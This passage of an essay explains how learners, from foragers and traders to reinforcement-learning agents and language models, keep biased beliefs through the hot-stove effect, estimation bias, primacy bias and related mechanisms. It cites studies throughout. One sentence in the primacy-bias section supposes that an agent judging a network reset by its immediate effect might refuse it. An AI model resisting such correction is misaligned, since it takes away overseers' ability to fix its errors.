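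Overestimating the risky option is a mistake that corrects itself. If the option succeeded only 40% of the time, an agent whose first try succeeded would think far too highly of it. But the agent would then keep playing, and its failures would be certain to outnumber its successes eventually. An agent that underestimates the option avoids it, and so never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. The slot-machine player with a dogmatic prior was stuck for the same reason, but its designer gave it the false belief, whereas this agent formed its own from a single fair try.

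Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains when a bad start makes the learner sample an option less without avoiding it completely. In his example, payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The learner sees k payoffs, then h more if their average is positive or l more if it is negative. The average of everything it has seen then has an expected value of

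−σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)].

With k = 2, h = 10, l = 1 and σ = 1, the expected final average is −0.141, although the true mean is 0. If the first two payoffs average 1, the ten later ones dilute them, and the expected final average is about 0.17. If they average −1, the single later payoff dilutes them much less, and the expected final average is about −0.67. The bias disappears if h equals l, and it fades as the learner gathers more samples.

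Denrell also considers a Bayesian learner, which gives less weight to small samples. Such learners' beliefs are correct on average, but most of the learners still end up too pessimistic, because low opinions are more common and high opinions are more extreme. In one of his simulations, 57.7% of the learners finished with a negative belief, though only half of the true means were negative. None of them had reasoned badly, but someone who surveyed their opinions might conclude that they had a psychological bias.

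The effect also occurs in people. According to the research summary *Hot Stove Effect*, it explains why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, since someone who distrusts strangers avoids them and never learns otherwise. The summary also reports Dittmar and Duchin's finding that executives who had worked at firms hit by bankruptcy or other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. That fits the hot-stove effect, although a bad experience could also make someone cautious for other reasons.

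### Remedies for the hot-stove effect

Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, proved that exploration does not always prevent a learning agent from becoming averse to risk. They studied the *ε-greedy* rule, under which an agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise picks the action with the highest average payoff so far. If ε shrinks slowly enough, the agent tries every action infinitely often and eventually stops choosing actions that are worse on average. But when it repeatedly chooses between a certain payoff of 0 and an even chance of winning or losing 1, the probability that it picks the certain payoff approaches 1.

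This happens because the agent plays the risky option almost every round while its average is above 0, so the average soon changes. Once the average falls below 0, the agent plays the option only when exploring, so the average stays low for a long time. The two options are worth the same, so the agent loses nothing by avoiding the risky one. But in Haupt and Narayanan's simulations, the aversion also lasted a long time when the risky option was better. An observer might explain the agent's caution by a utility function like the square root of money, though its designer only programmed it to compare averages.

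Haupt and Narayanan describe two corrections. The first gives more weight to payoffs from actions the agent was unlikely to take, dividing each payoff by the square root of the action's probability. Dividing by the probability itself, the usual statistical method for removing bias from the estimate, made the agent risk-seeking in their simulations. The second adds a bonus to options the agent has tried less often. For an option tried N times in t rounds, the bonus is ρ√(log t / N), where ρ sets its size.

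Suppose the agent from the earlier example has tried the risky option once and failed, and has taken the safe one four times. With ρ = 1, the risky option scores 0 + √(log 5) ≈ 1.27 and the safe one scores 0.5 + √(log 5 / 4) ≈ 1.13, so the agent tries the risky option again. An option's bonus keeps growing while the agent neglects it, so the agent never permanently abandons any option.

Learning less efficiently also reduces this bias. Denrell and March found that learners take more risks and try more new things if they adapt slowly, adapt imprecisely or remember less reliably. A quick learner with a perfect memory can therefore be more biased than a slow, forgetful one, although less efficient learners also stay longer with options that really are bad.

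### Early commitment in language models

A language model can learn within a single prompt by reading the results of its earlier choices, without any change to its parameters. Tests of this kind of learning show something close to the hot-stove effect.

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had a model choose one of two helpers to answer an arithmetic question in each of 50 rounds. One helper was correct 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the model could see each helper's record so far. The researchers ran the test 30 times each with GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In most runs, the model settled on one helper within a few rounds and kept it, and in many runs that was the worse helper. An algorithm with an exploration bonus used the better helper much more consistently.

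The test is too narrow to support Choi and colleagues' claim that this is a fundamental limitation of current models. The two helpers are hard to tell apart. Even a learner that gave each of them 25 questions would rank them correctly only about three times in four, and using the worse one throughout gives only five fewer right answers in 50 on average. How early the models stopped checking is more informative. In another experiment, with groups of models, telling them to balance exploring with using what they knew often worked worse than picking helpers at random, while adding an explicit bonus improved their results.

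*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) found similar stubbornness in GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek. The models chose between two planets that each yielded gold 25% of the time. At the least random setting, the models made at least 80% of their choices for one planet in 90% to 97% of runs, whereas people split theirs about evenly. Favoring one planet did not reduce the models' expected gold, because the planets were equally good. When one planet paid 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models chose the better one at least 95% of the time at the same setting. They had to answer with a single letter, so the test is weak evidence about models that can reason before they choose.

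Testing the same model before and after training shows more directly what learning does. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to find the best of five options. One version was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for making the same choice as an algorithm that uses an exploration bonus. Over 300 rounds, the trained model chose the best option 86% of the time, up from 63% before training. But in six of the 64 test runs, it never chose the best option again after round 150. This happened in three runs with the algorithm that the trained model had learned to copy, and in none with the untrained model.

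These differences amount to only a few runs, but the model's written reasoning suggests a cause. The model had replaced the algorithm's bonus, 0.5√(log t / N), with one close to 0.5√(log(N + 1) / N). For an option tried once, the original bonus grows to about 1.19 by round 300, while the model's version stays at 0.42, so an option that starts badly may never be tried again. Chen and colleagues explain that the algorithm picks the option with the highest average most of the time, so a model can earn nearly all the reward by always doing that. Rounds that call for exploration are rare, and as with any rare state, reward does little to correct behaviour in them.

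Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found that reinforcement learning made Google's Gemma 2 models explore more. Before training, the models were very reluctant to explore. Given ten options and 50 rounds, the largest tried only about 65% of the options. The untrained Qwen model, by contrast, explored too much and picked the option with the highest average only 65% of the time over 300 rounds. Training may therefore have pushed both towards a strategy that earns more on average but can still include occasional permanent mistakes.

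Schmied and colleagues also found that the smallest Gemma model tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its prompt, even if that action had a low reward. With many repetitions, it did so 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model. They suggest that this tendency comes from training on human text, which teaches a model to continue patterns. The largest model mostly avoided this error but was still too greedy.

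### Overestimation from picking the highest estimate

Q-learning tends to overestimate the value of actions. Each update uses max_b Q(y, b), the highest value estimate among the actions b available in the next state y. If the estimates contain random errors, the highest is likely to be one whose error is positive. The maximum is then too high on average, even if each individual estimate is unbiased.

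Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent's estimates of them, X and Y, have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The larger estimate is

max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2.

The first term averages 0. The difference X − Y has a standard deviation of √2, so its absolute value averages 2/√π ≈ 1.13. The second term is half of that absolute value, so it averages about 0.56. With ten actions, the highest estimate averages about 1.54, even though every action has a true value of 0.

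The error then spreads to earlier states. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving to the state with ten worthless actions looks worth about 0.9 × 1.54 ≈ 1.39. An agent with this estimate would turn down a sure reward of 1 to get there.

The agent tends to discover these overestimates, because it tries the action that looks best and then lowers its estimate. Under the conditions of Watkins and Dayan's theorem, the overestimates disappear. More data also helps, since averaging 100 observations for each estimate, instead of using one, makes both the errors and the bias a tenth as large. The problem is more serious for an agent that learns from a fixed set of records and cannot test the action it rates highest. It also grows with the number of options. A company that picks the most promising of ten forecasts will tend to overestimate the result, and a machine that picks the best of a million plans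 using equally noisy estimates will tend to overestimate by more.

In 2010 the computer scientist Hado van Hasselt proposed *double Q-learning* to remove the overestimate. The agent keeps two tables, A and B, and picks one at random to update after each step. To update A, it looks up the action b* that has the highest value in table A for the new state y, but uses the value that table B gives for that action:

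A(x, a) becomes (1 − α) A(x, a) + α [r + γ B(y, b*)].

It swaps the tables' roles to update B. Each table learns from different steps, so luck that makes an action look good in A doesn't also make it look good in B. In the example with ten worthless actions, the value from B averages 0, which is correct.

When actions differ in value, however, double Q-learning tends to underestimate the best one. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, with the same random errors as before. Table A picks the better action about 76% of the time, so the value from table B averages 0.76. Ordinary Q-learning averages 1.20, so the two methods miss the true value of 1 by similar amounts in opposite directions. More data reduces either error, but an agent that underestimates an action may avoid it and not get that data.

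### Early experience that a network overfits

An agent with a neural network can have the evidence it needs in memory and still fail to learn from it. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how agents fit their earliest experiences too closely and then learn less from later ones. Early experience is also usually poor, because the agent collected it while still acting badly.

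Many of these agents store their experiences and train on them repeatedly, so they train more on the early ones. Suppose an agent stores one experience per step and then trains on one picked at random from everything stored so far. After 10,000 steps, it has trained on its first experience about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000 ≈ 9.8 times on average, but on the experience from step 5,000 only about 0.7 times. A look-up table could eventually correct for this, but a network already fitted to the early experiences may have trouble representing anything else.

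The remedy is to periodically reset some of the network's layers to random values while keeping the stored experiences. In the example, a layer reset at step 10,000 resumes training with all 10,000 experiences equally likely to be sampled. The agent loses some of its skill, relearns it from better data, and can then collect even better data. Resets improved results across many types of tasks and networks, while other common defences against overfitting did not have the same effect. In a simulated running task where primacy bias did not seem to be a problem, performance dropped after each reset but recovered within a few thousand steps.

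The agent therefore improves when its conclusions are erased and its observations are kept. People can't easily erase an opinion and relearn from the experiences that led to it. Someone outside the agent also has to decide on the reset, because an agent that judged it by its immediate effect would see its performance fall and might refuse.

### Rare events in small samples

Barron and Erev (2003) and Hertwig and colleagues (2004) reported that people who learn about an option by trying it often act as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are. When people read a description of the odds, they tend to give rare outcomes too much weight. Psychologists call this difference the *description–experience gap*.

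Small samples can produce this bias without any faulty reasoning. An outcome with a 10% chance is absent from 59% of samples of five. Someone who relies on five past experiences will therefore usually ignore it, but will overestimate how common it is if it appears among them.

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave the same four tasks to 110 people and two language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In each task, participants chose between options A and B 100 times. After each choice, they saw the payoffs of both options, so they could still learn about an option they avoided. The hot-stove effect therefore cannot explain the results.

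The table gives the share of choices that went to B. The ranges for the models cover both models and two ways of presenting the history of outcomes. The last two columns give calculated shares for two simple rules. The first rule chooses whichever option did better in the last round, and the second chooses whichever did better in three past rounds recalled at random. Both rules break ties with a coin toss.

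| Option A | Option B | People | Language models | Last round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (90%) or −10 (10%) | 71% | 74–90% | 90% | 73% |
| 0 | −1 (90%) or 10 (10%) | 28% | 14–49% | 10% | 27% |
| 6 or 0 (50% each) | 8 when A pays 6, otherwise 0 | 91% | 59–96% | 75% | 94% |
| 6 or 0 (50% each) | 9 when A pays 0, otherwise 0 | 65% | 50–61% | 50% | 50% |

In both tasks, people and models mostly chose the option that is worse on average (B in the first, A in the second). So they acted as though the rare outcome mattered less than it does, and in most cases the models did so more strongly than people.

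Horowitz and Plonsky then found that the models' choices matched the last-round rule 78% to 91% of the time on average, compared with 67% for people. In the first task, the models mostly avoided B for one round after it lost 10, then went back to choosing it as before. People were most willing to choose B three rounds after the loss, and then became more cautious again. People also reacted oddly to surprises. If they had chosen A and saw that B would have lost them 10, they chose B next 58% of the time, compared with 48% after seeing that B would have won them 1.

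Horowitz and Plonsky's explanation is that people look for patterns in the sequence of outcomes, whereas the models mainly follow the latest outcome. Assuming that people recall three past rounds at random predicts their overall choices well in the first three tasks, but it doesn't predict this reaction to surprises and does badly on the fourth task. Two learners can therefore have the same bias for different reasons, and a remedy that works for one may not work for the other. For example, a longer memory would not help a model that doesn't use most of the history it already has.

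Part of the apparent bias in the first task comes from a lack of evidence. Someone who kept a perfect record of all 100 rounds would still have a 45% chance of finding that B had the higher average, because B comes out ahead whenever it has lost nine times or fewer. They would need a perfect record of about 3,000 rounds to identify the right option 95% of the time. People and models still chose B more often than a perfect record would justify, but no learner could have reliably avoided the error in 100 rounds.

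The models in this study date from 2024 and had to give one-character answers, so they could not write out a calculation. Their reliance on the latest outcome may not be general. In the experiment with the two planets, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek switched after at most 10% of losses at the least random setting. However, those models received only the outcome of their own choice, which gave them less reason to switch.

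### Learning more from good news than from bad

A learner can also react differently to good and bad results. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, gave language models three learning tasks from psychology. The models learned more from results that were better than expected than from results that were worse, but the pattern reversed for options they had not chosen. Both patterns favour the choice already made. The asymmetry disappeared when the task did not imply that the model was making the choices. Schubert and colleagues note that the way a problem is framed also affects how people learn.

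To see what this does to beliefs, suppose an option pays 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing. After a good result the learner moves its estimate V a fraction α₊ of the way towards 1, and after a bad one it moves V a fraction α₋ of the way towards 0. The estimate stops drifting when the upward and downward movements balance on average, which happens when p α₊(1 − V) = (1 − p) α₋V. Solving for V gives

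V = p α₊ / [p α₊ + (1 − p) α₋].

If the two rates are equal, V equals p and the learner is right on average. If α₊ is twice α₋, the learner's estimate for an option that gives a reward half the time settles around two-thirds, so more experience does not correct the error.

This is a belief error, but it can improve choices, for example by counteracting the hot-stove effect. Suppose the agent choosing between 0.5 for certain and a 60% chance of 1 starts with the correct estimate of 0.6 for the risky option. If it learns at a rate of 0.3, a single failure lowers the estimate to 0.42 and it switches permanently to the certain option. If it learns from failures at a rate of only 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.54 and it tries the risky option again. The chance that it switches within the first two tries drops from 40% to 16%.

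Optimistic asymmetry can also help a learner choose the better option when success is rare, but it can hurt when success is common. Suppose two options pay 10% and 20% of the time. A learner with α₊ twice α₋ settles on estimates of about 0.18 and 0.33, so the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.15. If it chooses in proportion to exp(estimate / 0.1), ignoring random variation in the estimates, it picks the better option 82% of the time, compared with 73% if the two rates were equal. If the options pay 80% and 90% of the time, the same asymmetry shrinks the gap from 0.10 to 0.06, and the learner picks the better option 64% of the time instead of 73%.

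Schubert and colleagues found similar asymmetries in idealised agents that had learned how to learn by practising many tasks for reward. Reward-based training can therefore produce the asymmetry without any human text to copy it from. The asymmetry probably helped those agents earn reward in the tasks they practised, but it could make them earn less in tasks where success is more common.

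## How far evolution, markets and experience correct human biases

Several processes correct people's errors, although Naudé and Omohundro compare machines that can repair themselves with people who cannot. Natural selection acted on the decisions of people's ancestors, traders who misjudge a market lose money to other traders, and people learn from experience. Where these processes fail to correct human errors, machines might keep errors for the same reasons.

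### Errors that natural selection leaves

Omohundro used the example of the bird that attacked its reflection to show that selection corrects errors only in situations that arise. He added that when psychologists find irrationality in people, it is always in situations that were uncommon during human evolution.

Selection also doesn't favor one rule over another when both work equally well in the environment where they evolved. In *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) point out that such rules may perform very differently in a new environment, such as a laboratory, and some may perform very badly. Similarly, for the video-game agents, learning to seek coins and learning to go right worked equally well until the designer moved the coin.

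In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) let starlings choose between options that gave food with different probabilities after a delay. The birds strongly preferred an option that signalled immediately whether food was coming, even though it gave food less often and they couldn't use the information. The preference disappeared when the signal came only just before the food was due.

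In the wild, early information is useful because it lets a predator abandon a hopeless chase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chase takes 1 second to start and 10 more to finish. A bird catches one kind of prey 40% of the time and can tell as soon as the chase has started whether it will succeed. It catches another kind 50% of the time but finds out only at the end. Because the bird can give up hopeless chases of the first kind, they take 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 seconds on average and yield 0.08 catches a second. The second kind yields 0.5/11, or about 0.045, so preferring the first nearly doubles the bird's catch. In the laboratory the bird has to wait out the full delay whatever it learns, so the first option yields only 0.4/11, or about 0.036, and the same preference gets it less food.

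### Optimal choices that look circular

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, show that selection can fail to remove circular preferences even from common situations, where Omohundro's account suggests it should. In their model, an animal's best choice depends on its energy reserves and on which other options are present, because an option it doesn't choose now can serve as insurance against bad luck later.

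A smaller example shows how this works. An animal has to survive two days. It can go one day without food, but a second day without food kills it. There are three places to forage:

| Place | Chance of escaping predators each day | Chance of finding food each day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 40% |
| C | 75% | 90% |

The animal's environment has only two of the places, and both will still be there on the second day. If the animal eats on the first day, it spends the second in the safer place. Otherwise, it has to go wherever it is most likely to both escape and eat.

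Suppose A and C are available. A hungry animal would go to C on the second day and survive with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. If it starts at A, its chance of surviving both days is therefore

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.675 = 0.74.

If it starts at C, the chance is

0.75 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.675) ≈ 0.726.

So it should start at A. The same calculation for each pair gives:

| Places available | Chance of survival from each start | Better start |
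|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 45.6%, B 47.4% | B |
| A and C | A 74.0%, C 72.6% | A |
| B and C | B 58.0%, C 59.1% | C |

The animal picks B over A, A over C, and C over B. When C is available, the animal can start in the safe place with little food, because C will probably keep it alive if it goes hungry. When the only fallback is B, a hungry animal survives the second day 32% of the time, so it does better to look for food straight away.

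Each of this animal's choices gives it the best chance of survival, so it isn't making a mistake. "Start at A, with C to fall back on" and "start at A, with B to fall back on" are different prospects, although an observer who records only the first choice would write down A both times. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* that the axioms of rational choice apply to one-off choices, which can include a choice between complete plans for how to behave. When this animal's complete plans are ranked by chance of survival, the ranking contains no cycles.

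An animal can still make real mistakes if its environment changes. If an experimenter offers a different pair of options each day, today's options no longer predict tomorrow's. The animal may keep choosing A over C, relying on a fallback that is no longer available. Fawcett and colleagues suggest that animals in laboratory tests may be doing this.

The result does not depend on hunger either. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston later found circular choices in an animal that maximises its long-run rate of food gain, provided that its options take different amounts of time (*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*). The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* applies this to a developer who renovates one house at a time. Another good house may still be for sale after a quick renovation but gone after a slow one, so the best house to buy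 can depend on a house that the developer would not buy now.

These models show that selection *can* produce circular choices, but researchers disagree about how often animals and people make them. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reanalyzes data from Amos Tversky's 1969 study and more than 20 others, and concludes that unambiguous evidence of circular preferences is lacking. People's choices vary from one occasion to the next, so a few circular choices may appear by chance even if the underlying preferences are not circular.

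### What selection maximises

Selection can also favour what looks like a false belief. Suppose good and bad years are equally common. A bold type of animal doubles its numbers in a good year and keeps only 40% of them in a bad one, while a cautious type grows by 20% in a good year and keeps 90% in a bad one. The bold type has the higher average yearly growth factor, 1.2 against 1.05. But growth compounds, so over one good year and one bad year the bold type's numbers change by a factor of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the cautious type's by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. After ten good years and ten bad ones, the bold type has shrunk to about a tenth of its starting numbers and the cautious type has more than doubled.

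Someone who wanted the highest average for a single year would choose the cautious strategy only if they thought the chance of a bad year was above about 62%. The surviving animals therefore behave like pessimists. Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a model of choice under risk. They also argue that an organism can't use fitness to guide its decisions, because fitness takes longer than a lifetime to play out, so it has to rely on substitutes that give feedback soon enough to learn from.

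In other conditions, selection favours optimism. Fawcett and colleagues describe an animal that must survive many days to breed, in a place where predators are either always common or always rare. If predators are common, the animal will almost certainly die however careful it is. Its caution makes a difference only if predators are rare, so it should behave as if they were.

Fawcett and colleagues accept that explanations like these are easy to invent after the fact, and say that the models have to predict which species will show a bias most strongly. They expect stronger biases in animals that depend on clumped, short-lived food, such as fruit and nectar, than in grazers with a steady supply. They also allow that an error may persist because it does too little harm for selection to remove it, or because the brain has no easy way to avoid it.

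Omohundro was therefore right about the bird, but his claim about human irrationality is too simple. Some apparent errors may be the best available behaviour for surviving or leaving more descendants in common conditions, though the animal or person may want neither.

### Which traders a market keeps

Economists have long argued that markets drive out traders with mistaken beliefs, because those traders lose their money to traders with accurate beliefs. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) work out when this happens.

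In their main example, one of two events, A or B, happens each period, and traders can buy one ticket that pays out if A happens and another that pays out if B happens. This makes the market *complete*, meaning traders can bet on everything that might happen. Each trader's utility is the logarithm of consumption, and all of them discount the future at the same rate. Each trader therefore does best by saving the same fraction of their wealth every period and dividing the savings between the two tickets according to their beliefs. Someone who thinks A has a 60% chance puts 60% of their savings on A. The price of an A ticket, relative to the price of both tickets together, is the average probability that traders assign to A, weighted by their wealth.

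Suppose A really has a 60% chance. Ann believes this, while Bob thinks the chance is 50%, and they start with equal wealth. Each time A happens, Ann's wealth relative to Bob's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Each time B happens, it is multiplied by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio rises on average by

0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8 ≈ 0.020

a period. After 100 periods with the usual mix of events, Ann has about 7.5 times as much as Bob. After 500 she has more than 20,000 times as much, and the price reflects her belief almost exactly. Neither of them has learned anything. But their shares of the wealth change just as a Bayesian's probabilities for two rival hypotheses would, so the price behaves as if the market were learning.

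The quantity 0.020 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Bob's belief from the true probabilities, the same measure that served earlier as the cost of departing from a habit. For traders in complete markets more generally, Blume and Easley define a *survival index*,

log β − D,

where β is the trader's discount factor and D is the divergence of the trader's beliefs from the truth. Any trader whose index is below the highest ends up consuming almost nothing. Under their assumptions, attitudes to risk make no difference to who disappears.

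Patience can therefore make up for bad beliefs. If Ann's β is 0.95 and Bob's is 0.98, her index is log 0.95 ≈ −0.051 and his is log 0.98 − 0.020 ≈ −0.040. Bob now drives Ann out of the market, and the price of A settles at the wrong value, 50%. Ann has no reason to regret this, because she wanted to consume early and did, and she wasn't trying to end up with a large share of the wealth.

When every trader is wrong, market selection favors the least wrong, which can make the price less accurate. Suppose A has a 60% chance, and wealth is split equally between Bob, who thinks the chance is 50%, and Carol, who thinks it is 70%. The price starts at the correct 60% because their errors cancel out. But Carol's divergence from the true chance is about 0.023, slightly more than Bob's 0.020. If they are equally patient, Bob very slowly takes all the wealth and the price falls to 50%. *The wisdom of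 the crowd in dynamic economies* identifies this loss of offsetting errors as a general problem with models in which markets select the most accurate trader.

Real traders can change their minds. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that, other things being equal, complete markets favour traders who learn by Bayes's rule and whose prior includes the truth as a possibility.

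The same paper proves that the result can fail in *incomplete* markets, where traders can't bet on everything they disagree about. Suppose Ann and Bob can only save. Ann correctly judges her risk of losing her job, while Bob greatly overestimates his. Bob saves more as a precaution, so he may well end up richer because of his mistake. How much more he saves depends on the shape of his utility function, which fits Blume and Easley's finding that utility functions can affect long-run survival in incomplete markets.

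Real markets are incomplete in a way that protects people from elimination. In the complete-market model, every trader receives new income each period, so a losing trader's consumption can fall almost to zero only if they have already promised that income to others. Most people can't sell their future wages, so someone who loses all their savings on bad investments still gets paid next month. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) examines borrowing limits and other restrictions on trade among people with different beliefs, and describes circumstances that favour such limits.

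None of this gives much support to Naudé's claim that evolutionary pressure removes agents that don't maximise expected utility. All the traders in the model already maximise expected utility and differ only in their tastes, patience and beliefs. The theorem covers only errors in belief, so it doesn't show whether a market would ever remove someone with the Allais preferences. And when a market does eliminate mistaken traders, they lose their money but don't necessarily correct their mistakes.

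### What experience teaches people

People who stay in a market may still learn from it. Economists have tested this with the *endowment effect*, a tendency to value things more because one owns them. In the usual test, experimenters give each participant one of two items at random, such as a mug or a pen, and offer to swap it for the other. Without the effect, half of the participants should swap if the items are equally common, whatever share prefers the mug. For example, if 70% prefer the mug, then 30% of those with a mug and 70% of those with a pen should swap. In practice, fewer than half of participants do.

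John List tested the endowment effect at a sports-card show (*Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, 2003). Ordinary visitors were reluctant to swap an item they had been given for another of similar value, but the most experienced dealers were not. Trading experience may remove the bias, or people without the bias may be more likely to become dealers.

Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, asked what experienced traders learn. They distinguished uncertainty about which item one prefers from uncertainty about trading itself, such as whether the other party can be trusted, and suspected that the second matters more. In their experiment, participants who first had to give up their items in a series of exchanges were no longer reluctant to trade. As in the hot-stove effect, someone who avoids trading never discovers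 that most trades are harmless, so correcting the error may take compulsion or unusually long exposure to a market.

Market experience does not remove every bias. John List found in 2002 that professional card dealers could value a set of cards less when it included extra, inferior ones. A dealer who makes this mistake sees only one version of the set, so he doesn't get to compare the two bids. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported in 2003 that irrelevant numbers influence how much people say something is worth, and that this influence persisted through repeated markets.

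In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu directly tested Omohundro's mechanism. They studied *preference reversals*, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. For example, someone might prefer a 90% chance of $4 to a 20% chance of $20, yet value the first at $3.50 and the second at $5. A trader can sell them the long shot for $5, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for $3.50, leaving them with no bet and $1.50 less. Chu and Chu put people through trades of this kind, and the reversals largely subsided after a few rounds.

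So people can correct a preference error when someone exploits it in front of them. But the conditions were very favourable, because the loss was certain and came within minutes, and the same trader repeated the same offer. People also can't tell from the loss which preference was wrong. The person in the example could stop it by pricing the long shot at $3.50, or by choosing the long shot over the safer bet. Either change would make them consistent on these two bets without necessarily changing how they choose a pension.

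### When feedback replaces one bias with another

Most feedback is less clear than a money pump. In *From Anomalies to Forecasts* (2017), Ido Erev and colleagues examined 14 known anomalies, including the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes. Participants chose between gambles with and without feedback on how earlier choices had turned out. They showed the usual neglect of rare outcomes in choices from experience, and feedback also made them more sensitive to the probability of immediate regret, meaning the chance that the other option would turn out to have paid more.

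That habit is harmful if the option that usually pays more occasionally loses a great deal. It can also make someone look more rational than they are. The Allais chooser takes the sure million to avoid a 1% chance of getting nothing. If that person played the gambles many times and came to ignore the 1% chance, they would take the riskier gamble in both pairs. Their choices would then fit a single utility function, but only because they had replaced a preference error with a belief error, and they would do badly on any problem in which a 1% chance matters.

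Training can sometimes correct errors that ordinary feedback does not. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019), Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge gave graduate students one session of training against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The students also worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, without being told that it was related to the training. Course timetables determined whether a student did the training before or after the case. Students trained before the case were less likely to choose the inferior solution that it at first seemed to support.

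The lesson therefore carried over to a new task without a reminder. Timetables rather than random assignment decided the order, so the two groups could have differed in other ways. The study also measured only the bias that the training targeted, so it can't show whether the students became less prone to others.

### Whether machines differ in kind or in amount

People correct errors best when they see the result of a choice quickly, when the result clearly shows that the choice was wrong, and when the same situation keeps coming back. Card dealers and the participants in Chu and Chu's experiment had all three advantages, while someone choosing a career or a pension has almost none. Training algorithms depend on the same conditions. For example, KataGo played millions of games and still misjudged a ring of stones that hardly ever appeared in them.

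Much of the difference between people and machines is in how much feedback they get. Suppose a mistake shows up in one decision out of 1,000. Someone who makes one such decision a week will see it about once every 19 years, while a program that makes 1,000 decisions a second in a simulator will see it about once a second. This is a large advantage where a good simulator exists, but a faster computer doesn't speed up results that come only from the real world. A machine that chooses pensions has to wait decades to see how they turn out, just as a person does, though it can keep records of many more cases.

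Engineers can also correct machines in ways that are impossible with people. They can return a program to the same situation and see what happens if it chooses differently, or erase its conclusions and keep its observations. Once they have corrected one copy, they can give every other copy the correction, whereas each new card dealer has to learn to trade. But someone has to notice the error first, and copying spreads unnoticed errors just as efficiently. An investor who misjudges a risk may lose money to one who doesn't, but if every investor runs the same program, nobody is on the other side of the bet to expose the mistake.

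## Cognitive biases in language models compared with humans

Language models can answer the same written questions that psychologists have asked people since the 1970s, so researchers can compare their answers directly with people's. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski gave models questions whose tempting answer is wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. Among OpenAI's early models, larger ones gave the tempting answer more often, but the first ChatGPT models mostly avoided it. In 2024 Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi tested seven models on classic bias problems. The models made many errors, though often not the ones people make, and a model could give different answers when asked the same question again.

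Developers have since replaced all of those models. Later tests suggest that newer models make far fewer belief errors, but the results for preference errors are less clear.

### A belief test with two urns

Suppose two-thirds of the balls in urn A are marked N, and half of those in urn B are. Someone rolls a die, picks urn A on a 1 or 2 and urn B otherwise, and doesn't reveal which. They draw six balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, and four are marked N.

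Two-thirds of the sample is N, just as in urn A, so it is tempting to guess A. Urn A gives four Ns with probability 15 × (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)² ≈ 0.329, and urn B with probability 15 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.234. But the die made A only half as likely as B to begin with. By Bayes's rule, the probability of A is

(1/3 × 0.329) / (1/3 × 0.329 + 2/3 × 0.234) ≈ 0.41,

so B is the better guess. Someone who ignored the die would put the probability of A at 0.58 and guess wrongly.

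Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, reanalysed four experiments of this kind with 382 people in total, and gave the same tasks to three generations of OpenAI's GPT models. They scored each participant's *decision efficiency*, the chance of picking the right urn under the participant's rule divided by the chance under Bayes's rule. In the example, the best rule is to pick A only after five or six Ns, which is right 71% of the time. A participant who ignores the die also picks A after four Ns and is right 66% of the time, an efficiency of 93%. Tossing a coin scores 70%, so the scale in effect starts there.

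GPT-3.5, from 2022, had an efficiency of 75%. GPT-4, from 2023, reached 93%, and GPT-4o, from 2024, reached 99%. People averaged 96%. Mu and colleagues also checked the models' written workings for errors. GPT-3.5 ignored the prior probability of each urn. GPT-4 usually used Bayes's rule but made algebra mistakes, and GPT-4o made far fewer. In the example above, ignoring the die lowers efficiency by only 7%, so GPT-3.5 probably made other mistakes.

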